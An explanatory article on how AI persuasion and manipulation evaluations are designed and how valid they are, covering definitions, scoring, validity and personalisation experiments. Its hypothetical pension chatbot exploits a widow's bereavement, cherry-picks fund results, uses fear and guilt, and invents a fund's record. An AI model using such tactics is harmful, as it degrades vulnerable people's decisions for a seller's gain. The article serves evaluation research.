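# How valid are evaluations of AI persuasion and manipulation?

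## What these evaluations measure and what would make them valid

An evaluation of AI persuasion tests how far a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change what people believe or do. In some tests, volunteers state an opinion, talk with the model, and state their opinion again. In others, a second language model replaces the volunteers, either playing the person being persuaded (a simulated target) or grading the persuasive text (a model judge). Researchers also study logs of ordinary conversations with chatbots.

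Developers run such tests before they release a model. OpenAI has had its models play a con artist who tries to persuade another model to hand over money. Google DeepMind published manipulation results with its Gemini 3 Pro model, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods behind them. University groups and government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, also run their own tests. Developers' safety frameworks and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI both treat manipulation as a risk to assess (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026, *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*), so a score can affect whether a model is released.

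### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Suppose a 61-year-old has her pension in a cheap fund that tracks the stock market. Her provider runs a chatbot and would like her to move to its own managed fund, which holds more bonds and charges a higher fee.

Persuasion is intentional influence on another's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication, so it includes anything the chatbot writes in order to get her to move. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) add that the target must be able, at least in principle, to resist. This condition excludes coercion, such as the provider freezing her account until she agreed.

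The chatbot might point out that she retires in four years, that bonds usually fall less than shares in a crash, and that her yearly fee would rise from 0.2% to 1%. This is rational persuasion because the chatbot openly gives her reasons and evidence, and she can look them up, ask her brother about them, and say no.

Now suppose she has mentioned that her husband died in the spring. Each time she asks about the fee, the chatbot steers back to how frightening it would be to grow old alone and short of money. Nothing it says is false, but it keeps her from thinking about the fee. Manipulation works this way, by bypassing or impairing the target's reasoning. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's output as manipulative when it is likely to sway people by exploiting their mental shortcuts and biases,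 or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making.

Deception is manipulation through a false belief. For example, the chatbot deceives if it writes that the managed fund has never had a losing year when the fund lost a tenth of its value in 2022. Manipulation is in turn one kind of persuasion, but some authors use "persuasion" on its own to mean only rational persuasion, which matters when comparing papers.

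The word "intentional" is a problem because people disagree about whether a language model intends anything. Evaluators commonly avoid this dispute by writing the goal into the model's instructions, but that doesn't settle cases where a model misleads someone unprompted. If the chatbot had misstated the fund's record by mistake, the saver would still hold a false belief, and Jones and Bergen are willing to count that as deception in a loose sense. They reserve "strategic deception" for a system that gives true or false answers depending on which its instructions or rewards favour.

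### Where the line blurs in a test

The definitions are hard to apply to a transcript. Suppose the chatbot lists only the three years in which the managed fund beat the market. Every figure is correct and the saver can check them all, but she cannot check what the chatbot left out unless she already suspects an omission. Jones and Bergen give the selective use of facts as their example of a case with "no bright line" between rational persuasion and manipulation.

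Evaluators draw the line between persuasion and manipulation in different places. El-Sayed and colleagues (2024) list cherry-picking among the mechanisms that contribute to harmful persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues (2026), who build on that list, count eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency, but not cherry-picking. A chatbot that mentioned only favorable facts would therefore count as manipulative under the first list but not the second. Akbulut and colleagues would have found it hard to include cherry-picking, because everyone in their experiments, including the control group, received one-sided information by design.

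Fear raises a similar difficulty. A 61-year-old with all her savings in shares would have good reason to be frightened by the warning "If the market halves the year before you retire, you will not have time to recover." El-Sayed and colleagues accept that sound reasoning takes relevant emotions into account, and they concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". But "appeals to fear" is one of the eight cues, so a judge that scans for alarming language may well flag honest warnings as well as manipulative ones.

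Akbulut and colleagues built a model judge to detect the eight cues. Its accuracy was 94.8% on clear examples labeled by outside experts, but it matched human labels only 57% of the time on a harder set with many edge cases. The human labels were also unreliable, since experts and laypeople agreed with each other no better than chance on a small sample.

Classifying a message is difficult partly because an evaluator needs to know something about the person who receives it, as well as the text. El-Sayed and colleagues remark that an argument in technical language the audience cannot follow is manipulation presented as rational argument. A page of actuarial formulas could be rational persuasion for an actuary but manipulation for our saver.

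An honest argument can still lead the saver into a bad fund if neither she nor the chatbot knew some relevant fact, and she may end up in a good fund even though she was manipulated. El-Sayed and colleagues call harm from the method of persuasion "process harm" and harm from the result "outcome harm". An experiment that records only how far people changed their minds cannot distinguish the honest chatbot from the manipulative one.

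### Ability, willingness, propensity and efficacy

Even with the definitions fixed, "how persuasive is this model?" is at least four questions. Ability is how well the model persuades when it tries. To find the upper limit, evaluators use elicitation, which means using prompts, training and tools to bring out the model's best performance. Willingness is whether the model carries out the request. It may refuse openly or evade the task, for instance by writing a balanced comparison of two funds when told to sell one of them. Propensity is how often a behaviour, such as false urgency, appears under stated conditions, whether or not anyone falls for it. Efficacy is how much the interaction changes the target's beliefs or behaviour.

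A model can score high on one of these and low on another. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published automated tests on the same fifteen models. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, came first or second on four of the five tests of rational persuasion, and last or second to last on all three manipulation tests that gave stable scores. One of those three is a game in which the persuader must trick its target into saying a secret codeword. The model ranked low there because it refused every round and the researchers scored each refusal as zero, not because it was poor at argument.

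OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows the same gap less visibly. It hardly ever refused outright, but when asked to write misleading evidence for a false claim, it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. In the paragraphs that did support the falsehood, it won over the simulated target 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. The 91% may overstate its ability, since the claims a model agrees to defend may also be easier to defend. Even so, a low overall score on this test does not show that the model is unable to mislead.

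Evaluators can reasonably score a refusal as zero if they want to describe the model the public uses, or leave refusals out if they want to learn what the model can do when it complies. Academics can usually test only released models, so their scores reflect both a model's ability and its tendency to refuse. Developers can separate the two by testing a model before its final safety training.

Propensity can also rise without a detectable rise in efficacy. In the public policy part of Google DeepMind's study, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when its instructions called for such cues, compared with 8.8% when the instructions gave it only a goal. The two versions did not differ detectably in how often people changed their views. Judged by cue counts alone, the first version would have looked over three times as dangerous as the second.

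### Computing a persuasion effect

Tests on people usually summarize efficacy as the persuasion effect. Suppose 200 savers rate, from 0 to 100, how good an idea it would be to move to the managed fund. A computer randomly assigns them to two groups of 100. The treated group discusses the fund with the chatbot, while the control group spends the same time chatting about gardening. Everyone then rates the move again.

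The treated group's average goes from 40 to 49. It would be a mistake to credit the chatbot with all nine points, because the control group, which heard nothing about the fund, has gone from 40 to 42. People drift when they answer a question twice; they think it over, or they guess what the researcher hopes to see. Since chance alone decided who went where, the control group's drift is a good estimate of what the treated savers would have done without the chatbot. Subtracting it gives

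(49 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 9 − 2 = 7 points.

If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval around that 7 runs from about 1.5 to 12.5 with 100 people in each group, and from about 5.2 to 8.8 with 1,000. The average also doesn't show who moved. Everyone may have shifted a little, or one saver in ten may have shifted by 70 points and the rest didn't move.

The measured effect depends on the control group as well as the chatbot. Suppose the control savers had read a leaflet in favour of the managed fund and moved from 40 to 46. With the same chatbot conversations, the effect would be 9 − 6 = 3 points, and it would measure how much more the chatbot moved savers than the leaflet did. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group cards that argued for one side, so their results are not directly comparable with those of a study whose control group read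 nothing on the topic.

These evaluations also report odds ratios instead of points. If 30 of 100 treated savers switch from "against" to "for", the odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. If 20 of 100 control savers switch, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Dividing 0.43 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of about 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups.

### Reliability and the kinds of validity

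A test is reliable if it gives the same answer when someone runs it again. One way to check this is to split the test's items at random into two halves and see whether both halves rank the models alike. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine tests, and eight did well on this check, scoring from 0.82 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The ninth scored 0.74, and they left it out of most of their analysis. A reliable test can still be wrong in the same way every time, for example if the model judging the answers consistently scores long ones too high.

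Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. A model might score higher on a persuasion test because it persuades better, or because it writes at greater length, follows instructions more closely, or faces a simulated target that gives in to anyone. One useful check is whether the scores are too similar to those from a different kind of test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 AI tests and found that a widely used measure of social bias ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. In one of the nine tests, where the model argues for an opinion on a social or political issue, the ranking correlated at 0.90 with a plain measure of general knowledge and instruction-following. Some overlap is natural, because a more capable model should argue better, but a correlation this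 high makes it unclear how much the persuasion test adds to the general measure.

Persuasion tests have convergent validity if they rank models in a similar order. A correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse order. A common benchmark for tests of a single property is 0.7. Correlations among the eight reliable tests averaged only 0.25, or 0.29 after correcting for noise. Desai and colleagues caution that a low correlation may mean either that one of the tests is faulty or that both are sound but measure different things under the same name. Persuading a stranger to hand over a hundred dollars and defending a view on school policy could easily be separate skills.

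External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, settings and stakes. A saver whose answer moved seven points in a paid online study might not move her pension. In Google DeepMind's finance experiment, British and American participants could stake a bonus of one pound or one dollar on a choice between two invented funds. This is closer to a real decision than ticking a box, but the stakes are far smaller than a life's savings. The results also varied by country, with participants in India differing from those in the UK and the US on most measures.

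Persuasion tests can't be checked against a trusted reference, as a thermometer can be checked against a better thermometer, because no one knows how persuasive any model truly is. Desai and colleagues write that few if any AI tests have been validated this way, so a new test can only be compared with an older one that may itself be invalid. Dementaviciute and colleagues therefore examined whether their nine tests agree, rather than which one is right. They reasoned that agreement would prove little, but consistent disagreement would show that the tests cannot all be measuring the same thing.

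Experiments on people are the closest thing to a standard, and they are most useful where the stakes are low. Their results vary with the model, the subject and the design of the conversation. Nobody can run the decisive experiment for the harms that worry regulators most, because it would mean, for example, exposing real savers to a manipulative chatbot to see whether they lose their pensions.

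## How evaluators decide what a model needs to know about its target

A pension provider's chatbot would already have a 61-year-old saver's file when she opened a chat window, including her age, her balance, the year she plans to retire, and perhaps a note that her husband died in the spring. In a typical experiment, the model has a topic and a side to argue but no information about the volunteer. If the provider's chatbot persuaded her and the experimenter's did not, the difference might be due more to the file than to the model.

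Target-specific context is the information the evaluated model has about the person it is trying to influence. Personalisation means using this context to tailor the message to that person. A model can have the context without using it, so an evaluator has to decide what to supply and then find out whether it made a difference.

### Kinds of context

Studies of personalised persuasion have produced conflicting results, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that some of the conflict comes from different definitions of personalisation. One team gives the model a personality score, another gives it a paragraph in the target's own words, and both call the output personalised.

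A demographic or personality profile describes the saver by traits she shares with other people, such as being a 61-year-old woman, a former nurse and cautious by temperament. Organisations can buy or infer such profiles for millions of people. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* reports four studies of tailored political messages and raises the possibility that software could infer personality from the text people read and then write messages to match, without a human supplying the profile.

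Her stated opinion and her reasons are more specific than her profile. Two widowed nurses of 61 might both want to stay in the cheap fund, one because her brother warned her about fees and the other because she cannot face the paperwork. Their profiles are identical, but a reply that addresses one woman's reason would not address the other's.

Private circumstances, such as the bereavement, a mortgage or a diagnosis, affect both what would be good for the saver and what would persuade her, so a chatbot can use the same fact to advise her properly or to exploit her.

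Earlier conversations differ from all of this because they affect the saver as well as the model. If the chatbot has spent two months helping her with tax forms, she may trust it. An evaluator can give a model a summary of those two months, but that won't make a new volunteer trust the model.

Finally, the setting of the decision covers where she makes it, how soon, whether she can reverse it, and whom she can ask. The meat-reduction test that Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted takes place either at a canteen lunch or in a social-media thread. Settings also determine whether a target can check what she hears. Our saver could phone her brother. In Google DeepMind's public policy experiment, participants could donate part of their bonus to a non-profit that the researchers had invented, but they couldn't look it up because the rules forbade them to leave the browser window.

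In practice, these kinds of information come mixed together. A woman who writes, "I nursed for thirty years, and since my husband died I can't bear to look at share prices" tells the model her occupation, her bereavement and a reason for her opinion in one sentence.

### What different strategies require

A model needs to know least about its target when it argues from evidence. Bonds usually fall less than shares in a crash, which is relevant to almost anyone close to retirement, and a chatbot can present the figures without knowing the reader's personality or anything about her marriage. Knowing the reasons for her current view would help it choose which figures to present. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tests how readily models attempt persuasion on subjects from favourite foods to joining a terrorist group. The test shows the model the target's opening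 statement and instructs it to argue "based on their own reasoning". Without that statement, the model could still argue, but it would have to guess which objection to answer.

Flattery depends on what the target has just said or done. "Good question" requires no context, and most people have learned to discount it. To praise the saver for keeping up her contributions through two recessions, a model needs her contribution history, and knowing her age group and politics adds little. A test that shows one message to a stranger can therefore include only the weakest form of flattery, and a poor result would be weak evidence about a chatbot that remembers what its users are proud of.

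An appeal to shared identity needs a group that the target belongs to and cares about. A profile may show that she belongs to a group but not that she cares about it. Many former nurses, for example, would be unmoved by "nurses like you are switching". The model doesn't need to know her reasons or her private circumstances, and it doesn't even need a profile if it appeals to a group that includes everyone. Akbulut and colleagues define pressure to conform to include the norms of society at large, so "most people are moving their savings" would fit their definition even if the model knew nothing about the reader.

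Lists of manipulative techniques often include both fear and guilt, but the two differ in what a model needs to know about its target. A model can appeal to people's fear knowing nothing about them, because a market crash frightens anyone with savings. The evaluator does need to know the circumstances to judge the appeal, because Akbulut and colleagues count an appeal to fear as manipulative when it exaggerates a real danger or invents one. Guilt requires somebody the target might have wronged or let down, so "Your children will end up paying for your care" won't work on someone who has no children.

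On political subjects, a model needs to know less about its target to use guilt, because it can accuse anyone of standing by while others suffer. This may help explain why appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on an out-group were the most common cues in Google DeepMind's policy conversations, even though the researchers don't describe giving the model a profile of the participant. The model can write some version of all three for a stranger, whether or not it is effective.

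Standard tests are least able to capture the strategy of trading on a relationship ("after all we've been through, I hoped you would trust me on this"). This strategy requires a shared history that the target has lived through, though not a demographic profile. Evaluators can write a fictional past into a simulated target's instructions, but with people they would have to let the relationship develop over weeks. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the contexts they did not study. Kowal and colleagues distinguish their direct instructions from cases where a system slowly builds trust with a user to avoid detection.

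### What published evaluations have supplied

Kowal and colleagues sort earlier evaluations largely by how personalised they are. In the most personalised design, the same person provides the context and then reports whether the conversation changed their mind, as in the 2024 experiments by Costello and colleagues on belief in conspiracy theories. Kowal and colleagues consider this design the most realistic, but also expensive and often unethical for dangerous subjects. In a cheaper design, one group of people writes the prompts and another judges how persuasive the replies are, as in Anthropic's 2024 persuasion study and an OpenAI test based on the ChangeMyView forum. The replies are then not personalised to the people judging them. Using a model as the judge has the same problem, and model judges have had limited success in matching human ratings. When models play both sides, researchers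 can simulate as much personalisation as they like, but they have to assume that the simulated target responds as a person would.

Other experiments vary what the model is told about the reader. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* compares messages that GPT-4 wrote with and without political and demographic facts about the reader. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* compares customised messages with a single generic one, and includes versions in which participants interact with the model. The table lists the information the model had in each case, from least to most specific.

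| Evaluation | Target | What the model had at the start | What it could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-rewriting test, as run by Dementaviciute and colleagues | No particular reader | A text to make more persuasive | Nothing |
| MakeMePay, as run by Dementaviciute and colleagues | Simulated | The role of a con artist seeking a donation | Whatever emerged in up to ten rounds |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Paid participants | A goal and a side to argue | Whatever emerged in five or more exchanges |
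| *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* | People | Political and demographic attributes (correct or incorrect), or none | Nothing |
| *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* | People | Characteristics of the reader, or none | More in the interactive versions |
| *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* | People | A personality type to write for | Nothing |
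| Kowal and colleagues | Simulated | The target's opening statement in its own words | Whatever emerged in three rounds |
| Costello and colleagues' 2024 experiments, as Kowal and colleagues describe them | People | Context that the person supplied | More during the conversation |

Whether a test is personalised does not depend simply on how new it is. In 2024, Google DeepMind already included persuasion among its tests of dangerous capabilities, in work by Phuong and colleagues, and OpenAI published MakeMePay. Dementaviciute and colleagues observe that both developers reported several tests together under the heading of persuasion, which encourages readers to treat them as measures of one thing even if they give the model quite different starting positions.

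A persuader model receives a simulated target's persona only if the evaluator passes it on. Akbulut and colleagues supplemented their human experiments with synthetic dialogues, and gave the model playing the participant one of four personas, which combined high or low expertise with high or low resistance. These personas were instructions for how the target should behave, given to the target's side of the conversation, so their variety is not evidence that the persuader could personalise.

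In Kowal and colleagues' test, too, the simulated target starts with a numerical belief between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale. The persuader receives the written statement but not the number. Their prompt for a neutral discussion, intended as a baseline, does include the number. A comparison of the two prompts would therefore vary the model's information as well as its goal.

### Where evaluators give their reasons

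Evaluators tend to explain their choice of subject and setting more fully than their choice of what to tell the model about its target. Akbulut and colleagues chose finance, health and public policy because the stakes are high and people use AI in those areas, and they worked in three countries because results from one might not hold in another. They also explain that one of their two sets of instructions represents the threat from an innocuous-looking prompt that only sets a goal, and the other represents the threat from a prompt written to manipulate. These descriptions leave open what the writer of either prompt would know about the target.

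They do list "highly personalised, subliminal techniques to exploit vulnerable populations" as future work. In the finance experiment, the researchers also asked participants about their attitude to risk and tested their financial literacy, which is information that would help a dishonest salesman. But they collected it after the participants had made their final decisions, so the model could not use it.

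The health experiment came closer to giving the model personal context. Participants picked whichever of sleep, digestion or inflammation concerned them most. The researchers say they offered this choice to keep people engaged, but it also meant that a model promoting a sleeping tablet could infer that its target slept badly.

Kowal and colleagues argue for personalisation in general, saying that tailoring to a person's identity, values or beliefs matters for persuasion. They also tested five alternative roles for the persuader, including a helper in a peer support forum, a virtual influencer and a political campaign strategist. Attempts at persuasion stayed fairly stable across the roles. This is evidence about the propensity to persuade, not efficacy, and the roles changed only one line of the instructions. A real campaign strategist has a voter database and a real peer supporter has read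 months of someone's posts, but in this test both roles began with the same opening statement.

Dementaviciute and colleagues advise evaluators to choose several tasks that match the risk they are assessing and to state, with every score, what they asked the model to do. Evaluators should also state with each score what the model knew about its target, though the recommendations don't mention this.

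### Choosing the context step by step

Evaluators should first decide whose use of the model a test represents, because this makes it easier to choose what the model should know about its target. A pension provider, a fraudster with a stolen mailing list and a companion app would each know different things about a saver, so "Could this model manipulate people over their pensions?" has no definite answer until the evaluator picks one.

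The evaluator next lists what that actor would have. The provider has her account and her correspondence, but probably not her brother's opinion of fund managers. The fraudster may have only her name, her email address and the name of her bank. The companion app may have a lot of information about her loneliness but none about her pension. The evaluator should also ask how accurate each item would be. Databases contain old addresses and wrong ages, and inferences about personality are even less certain than recorded addresses and ages.

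The evaluator must then decide whether to give the model the information or let the model discover it. Providing the information isolates the skill of using it and guarantees that every participant in the condition gets the same treatment. Letting the model ask questions also tests whether it can get the information, which is closer to how a chatbot on a public website would have to work. But a five-minute conversation may end before the model learns anything useful, and a volunteer may not tell an unfamiliar model what she would tell an assistant she uses every day.

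Comparisons are also complicated by what a model learns during the conversation. Suppose one group of savers talks to a model that has their files and another group talks to the same model without them. By the third exchange, savers in the second group may have told the model why they distrust managed funds. If both groups change their views equally, context could still be useful, because the model may have obtained the important part from the conversation. Transcripts can help evaluators detect this if they record when each relevant fact first appeared and whether the model's next replies used it.

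The last step is to check that the model used the information it had. An evaluator could show readers two savers' files and one message, and ask which saver the message was written for. If readers do no better than chance, the model has not personalised in any recognisable way, and it is unsurprising if personalisation shows no effect. If they do better, the personalisation may still be superficial, since a message that opens "As a former nurse" and then gives the standard sales pitch would pass. The experiment with GPT-4 included a stronger check, in which one group received messages tailored to incorrect attributes. If such messages persuade as well as correctly tailored ones, either the model made poor use of the attributes or the attributes did not matter for that subject.

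A risk estimate can be too low if the persuader lacks the context that makes a strategy work in real life, and too high if it has context that no real actor would have. An evaluator who tests "you know you can trust me" on people who started talking to the chatbot four minutes ago will probably see it fail, and might conclude that emotional dependence is not much of a risk. With a simulated target, an evaluator could easily make the opposite mistake by copying the target's whole persona into the persuader's instructions. One of Akbulut and colleagues' personas is a participant who knows little about the topic and tends to accept the assistant's advice. Including that description would reveal to the persuader that a confident assertion was likely to be enough.

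A condition that gives the model very rich context about its target is worth including, because elicitation already relies on prompts and tools that most users would never try, and future actors may have better data than present ones. That does not justify reporting only this condition, since a fraudster with a mailing list will not reach the upper limit it measures. Running a realistic condition alongside it requires more participants, but shows how much of the danger depends on data that someone would still have to collect.

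### What context is worth

The gain from context can be written as a formula. Let e(i, m) be the persuasion effect of message m on target i. Then

value of context = average over i of [the largest e(i, m)] − the largest, over m, of [the average of e(i, m)].

The term before the minus sign is the average effect when the sender chooses the best message for each target, and the term after it is the highest average effect the sender can get by sending everyone the same message.

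Suppose half the savers worry about a crash and half hate paperwork. Message A explains that the managed fund holds more bonds. Message B explains that the provider handles all the administration.

| | Effect on worried savers | Effect on savers who hate paperwork | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 8 points | 2 points | 5 points |
| Message B | 3 points | 7 points | 5 points |

Without any context, the provider sends everyone the same message and averages at most 5 points. If it knows each saver's type, it sends A to the worried savers and B to the others, and the average is (8 + 7) / 2 = 7.5 points. The value of context is the difference, 2.5 points.

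Real profiles contain errors. If the provider's profile is right 70% of the time for both types, worried savers move by 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5 points on average, and the others by 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 2 = 5.5. The overall average is 6 points, so the 30% error rate removes 1.5 of the 2.5 points that targeting could gain. If the profile were always wrong, the provider would send each saver the weaker message for her, and the average would drop to (3 + 2) / 2 = 2.5 points, half of what the provider could get by ignoring the profile. In this example, a profile that is right half the time yields 5 points, the same as ignoring it.

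The formula also shows why the comparison group matters. Comparing correct profiles with wrong ones gives 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 points, twice the value of context. This comparison is a good way to check that a message's fit makes a difference, but a sender without data would not deliberately send everyone the wrong message. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* estimates by simulation that advertisements matched to personality would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000 than a typical mismatch would, and 11,405 more than the worst possible match. Neither number measures the gain over the best single advertisement.

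A weak generic message can also make context seem more valuable than it is. Suppose message A moved the savers who hate paperwork by 6 points instead of 2. Sending A to everyone would achieve 7 points, and perfect targeting would still achieve 7.5, so context would add only half a point. Picking between A and B at random would achieve 6. An evaluator who used random messages as the comparison would put the gain at 1.5 points, three times the true value.

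*Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that separates these quantities. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the researchers randomly assigned more than 5,000 people to four groups. The first group received messages chosen to suit combinations of age, gender and party. The second received messages picked at random from the same set, and the third received the message that had done best in earlier tests on the public. The fourth, a control group, received only plain facts. The difference in persuasion between the first and third groups estimates the value of context as the formula defines it.

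Targeting did have an advantage on a single issue such as immigration, though the size of that advantage varied between policies. Using more data about each person did not increase it. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting on one attribute brought "just as much persuasive advantage" as targeting on several. In terms of the formula, once the sender knew one fact about a person, further facts seldom changed which message was best for them.

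Targeting can produce a gain only if people differ in which message moves them most. If each message moves everyone by the same amount, both halves of the formula are equal and even a perfect profile adds nothing. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) studied advertisements from an American presidential campaign and found small average effects with little variation, which seems to leave little room for targeting to help.

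This does not apply directly to a chatbot that knows the saver's reasons or circumstances. *Persuasive Political Targeting* (Druckman, 2023) described research on political targeting as "relatively scarce and scattered". The experiment by Tappin and colleagues concerned the choice among existing messages, so a profile could improve the choice but could not produce a new message. A language model can use the context to write a message that would not otherwise exist. If the chatbot knows about the bereavement, it might write message C, which explains how the managed fund would take over the accounts her husband used to look after. Message C might move her by 12 points, and a profile of her age and party would not have suggested it. To include this gain, the evaluator has to let the set of available messages grow with the context. A small value for demographic targeting then does not limit the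 value of personal knowledge.

An average can also hide an effect that is confined to a few susceptible people. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* cites a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no average effect on mobilisation but did affect particular subgroups. Voting is a different outcome from a change of opinion, but averaging can hide effects on either. Suppose context let a model move one saver in a hundred by 50 points and made no difference to the other ninety-nine. The average effect of context would be half a point. With 1,000 people in each group and the spread assumed in the earlier pension example, the margin of error would be nearly two points either way, so the evaluator would most likely detect no effect of personalisation. To detect it, the evaluator would have to decide beforehand who might be vulnerable, recruit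 enough such people, and analyse their results separately.

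## Experiments that vary what the model knows about the target

An evaluator who suspects that a model had too little information about its targets can provide more and rerun the test. To measure the effect of that information, the evaluator has to choose at random which targets' details the model receives. In the largest experiment of this kind, on British political issues, the information increased persuasion by less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Results from smaller experiments range from no gain to a gain that would matter a great deal if it replicated.

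Few experiments vary what the model knows about its target. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) counts only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation. Several results that people cite in favour of personalisation don't isolate its effect. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, mention a preprint in which people gave more to charity after a personalised chat than after a non-personalised chat on an unrelated topic. Either the personalisation or the change of topic could explain the larger donations. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, tested advertisements fitted to personality traits on 400 people, who preferred the language model's version 51.1% of the time and a human expert's 48.9%. The model and the expert both tailored their advertisements, so the comparison doesn't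 show what tailoring adds.

The same problem affects the experiments by Costello and colleagues, in which GPT-4 responded to each person's reasons for believing a conspiracy theory and belief fell by about 21%. That figure is the effect of the whole conversation, including all the evidence GPT-4 presented, and a chatbot that ignored the person's reasons might have achieved much of it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey whose current version covers work up to October 2025, nevertheless lists the result among the clear successes of tailoring.

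### Political messages and debates

In the microtargeting experiment described earlier (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote single messages using correct, incorrect or no attributes of each person, with up to nine attributes per person by Noels and colleagues' count. The messages changed opinions, but on average the tailored ones changed them no more than a well-written generic one. Noels and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues got a similar result with conversations about a Polish presidential election. When they removed the personalisation, the remaining broad arguments worked just as well.

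The best-known result on the other side comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, a working paper with a 2025 journal version. They recruited 820 people in the United States, asked each for their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and had them debate either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Topics ranged from whether the penny should stay in circulation to whether colleges should consider race in admissions. In some debates, one side could see the other's survey answers. When GPT-4 had these answers, it was also told to tailor its arguments to them.

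People who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal details had 81.7% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view than people who debated another human (95% confidence interval 26.3% to 161.4%). When GPT-4 had no details, the odds were 21.3% higher, which chance could easily explain. Both figures compare GPT-4 with human debaters, so the fact that only the first is statistically significant doesn't show that the details made the difference. Dividing 1.817 by 1.213 compares GPT-4 with and without the details, and gives an odds ratio of about 1.5 in favour of having them. Each of the two GPT-4 groups had only 150 people, and a rough reconstruction from the published interval puts the 95% limits on that ratio at about 1.0 and 2.3, so the details could have helped a lot or hardly at all.

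Human debaters who saw the same details did no better than those who didn't. If anything, their opponents held more firmly to their original views, but Salvi and colleagues could not distinguish this effect from chance.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) made the comparison with a sample large enough to detect much smaller gains. Their three experiments included 76,977 adults in the UK, most of whom talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Everyone first rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 and explained their rating in their own words. The researchers then tried three ways of using what they knew about each participant.

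The simplest method was to add the person's rating and explanation to the model's instructions. A more elaborate method was fine-tuning, or further training, on conversations that had persuaded people. About half of these conversations came with the person's rating and explanation plus nine other items: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their opinion and how much the issue mattered to them. The last method used a reward model, a second model trained to predict which reply would persuade a person most. At each turn it chose among at least 12 draft replies, either with or without the person's details, as assigned at random.

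Personalisation added 0.43 points when pooled over all three methods, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any experiment. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personalisation increased the effect by about a twentieth. Telling the model to argue from facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive, about five times as much as personalisation added.

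This is a much better test of context than one that supplies only age and party, because the person's own explanation shows the model which objection it has to answer. A weakness of the reward-model version is that the randomised details informed only the choice among drafts. If the saver's chatbot wasn't told that her husband had died, all 12 of its draft replies might ignore his death, and a selector that was told could only pick the least bad one.

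### Personality, donations and false profiles

Outside politics, the results favour tailoring more and the outcomes are softer. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT write marketing, health and political messages suited to people's psychological profiles. According to Noels and colleagues, the matched messages generally did better than unmatched or generic ones, even when readers knew that an AI had written them. The gains were larger for openness and extraversion than for other traits, and were larger and more consistent for ratings of a message's persuasiveness than for how much people said they would pay or donate.

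That last difference matters because people can admire an argument and still keep their opinion. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a later study of a chatbot that argued against people's views, one participant said the chatbot had made valid points but hadn't changed their mind, "because I already had a very strong opinion". For this reason, the study treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude movement as separate outcomes.

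Caffier and colleagues measured donations as well as ratings. They showed Americans six social-media posts from cancer charities and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Each person saw three pairs of posts, with one post in each pair written by a human and the other by GPT-4.5. One pair was generic, one was written for people of their age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and one was written for someone who differed from them on all four. For example, an older, right-leaning, religious man would see a post aimed at a young, left-leaning woman with no religion.

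In the first experiment, with 658 people, posts based on correct profiles brought in more money than posts based on false profiles, but no more than generic posts. In the second, with 642 people, they brought in more than either. The table gives results from the second experiment.

| Outcome | Generic | Correct profile | False profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus per post, all authors | 11.1% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
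| Rated persuasiveness (1 to 7), GPT-4.5's posts | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.55 |
| Rated persuasiveness (1 to 7), human posts | 4.40 | 4.53 | 4.44 |
| Likes minus dislikes (−1 to 1), GPT-4.5's posts | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Likes minus dislikes (−1 to 1), human posts | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

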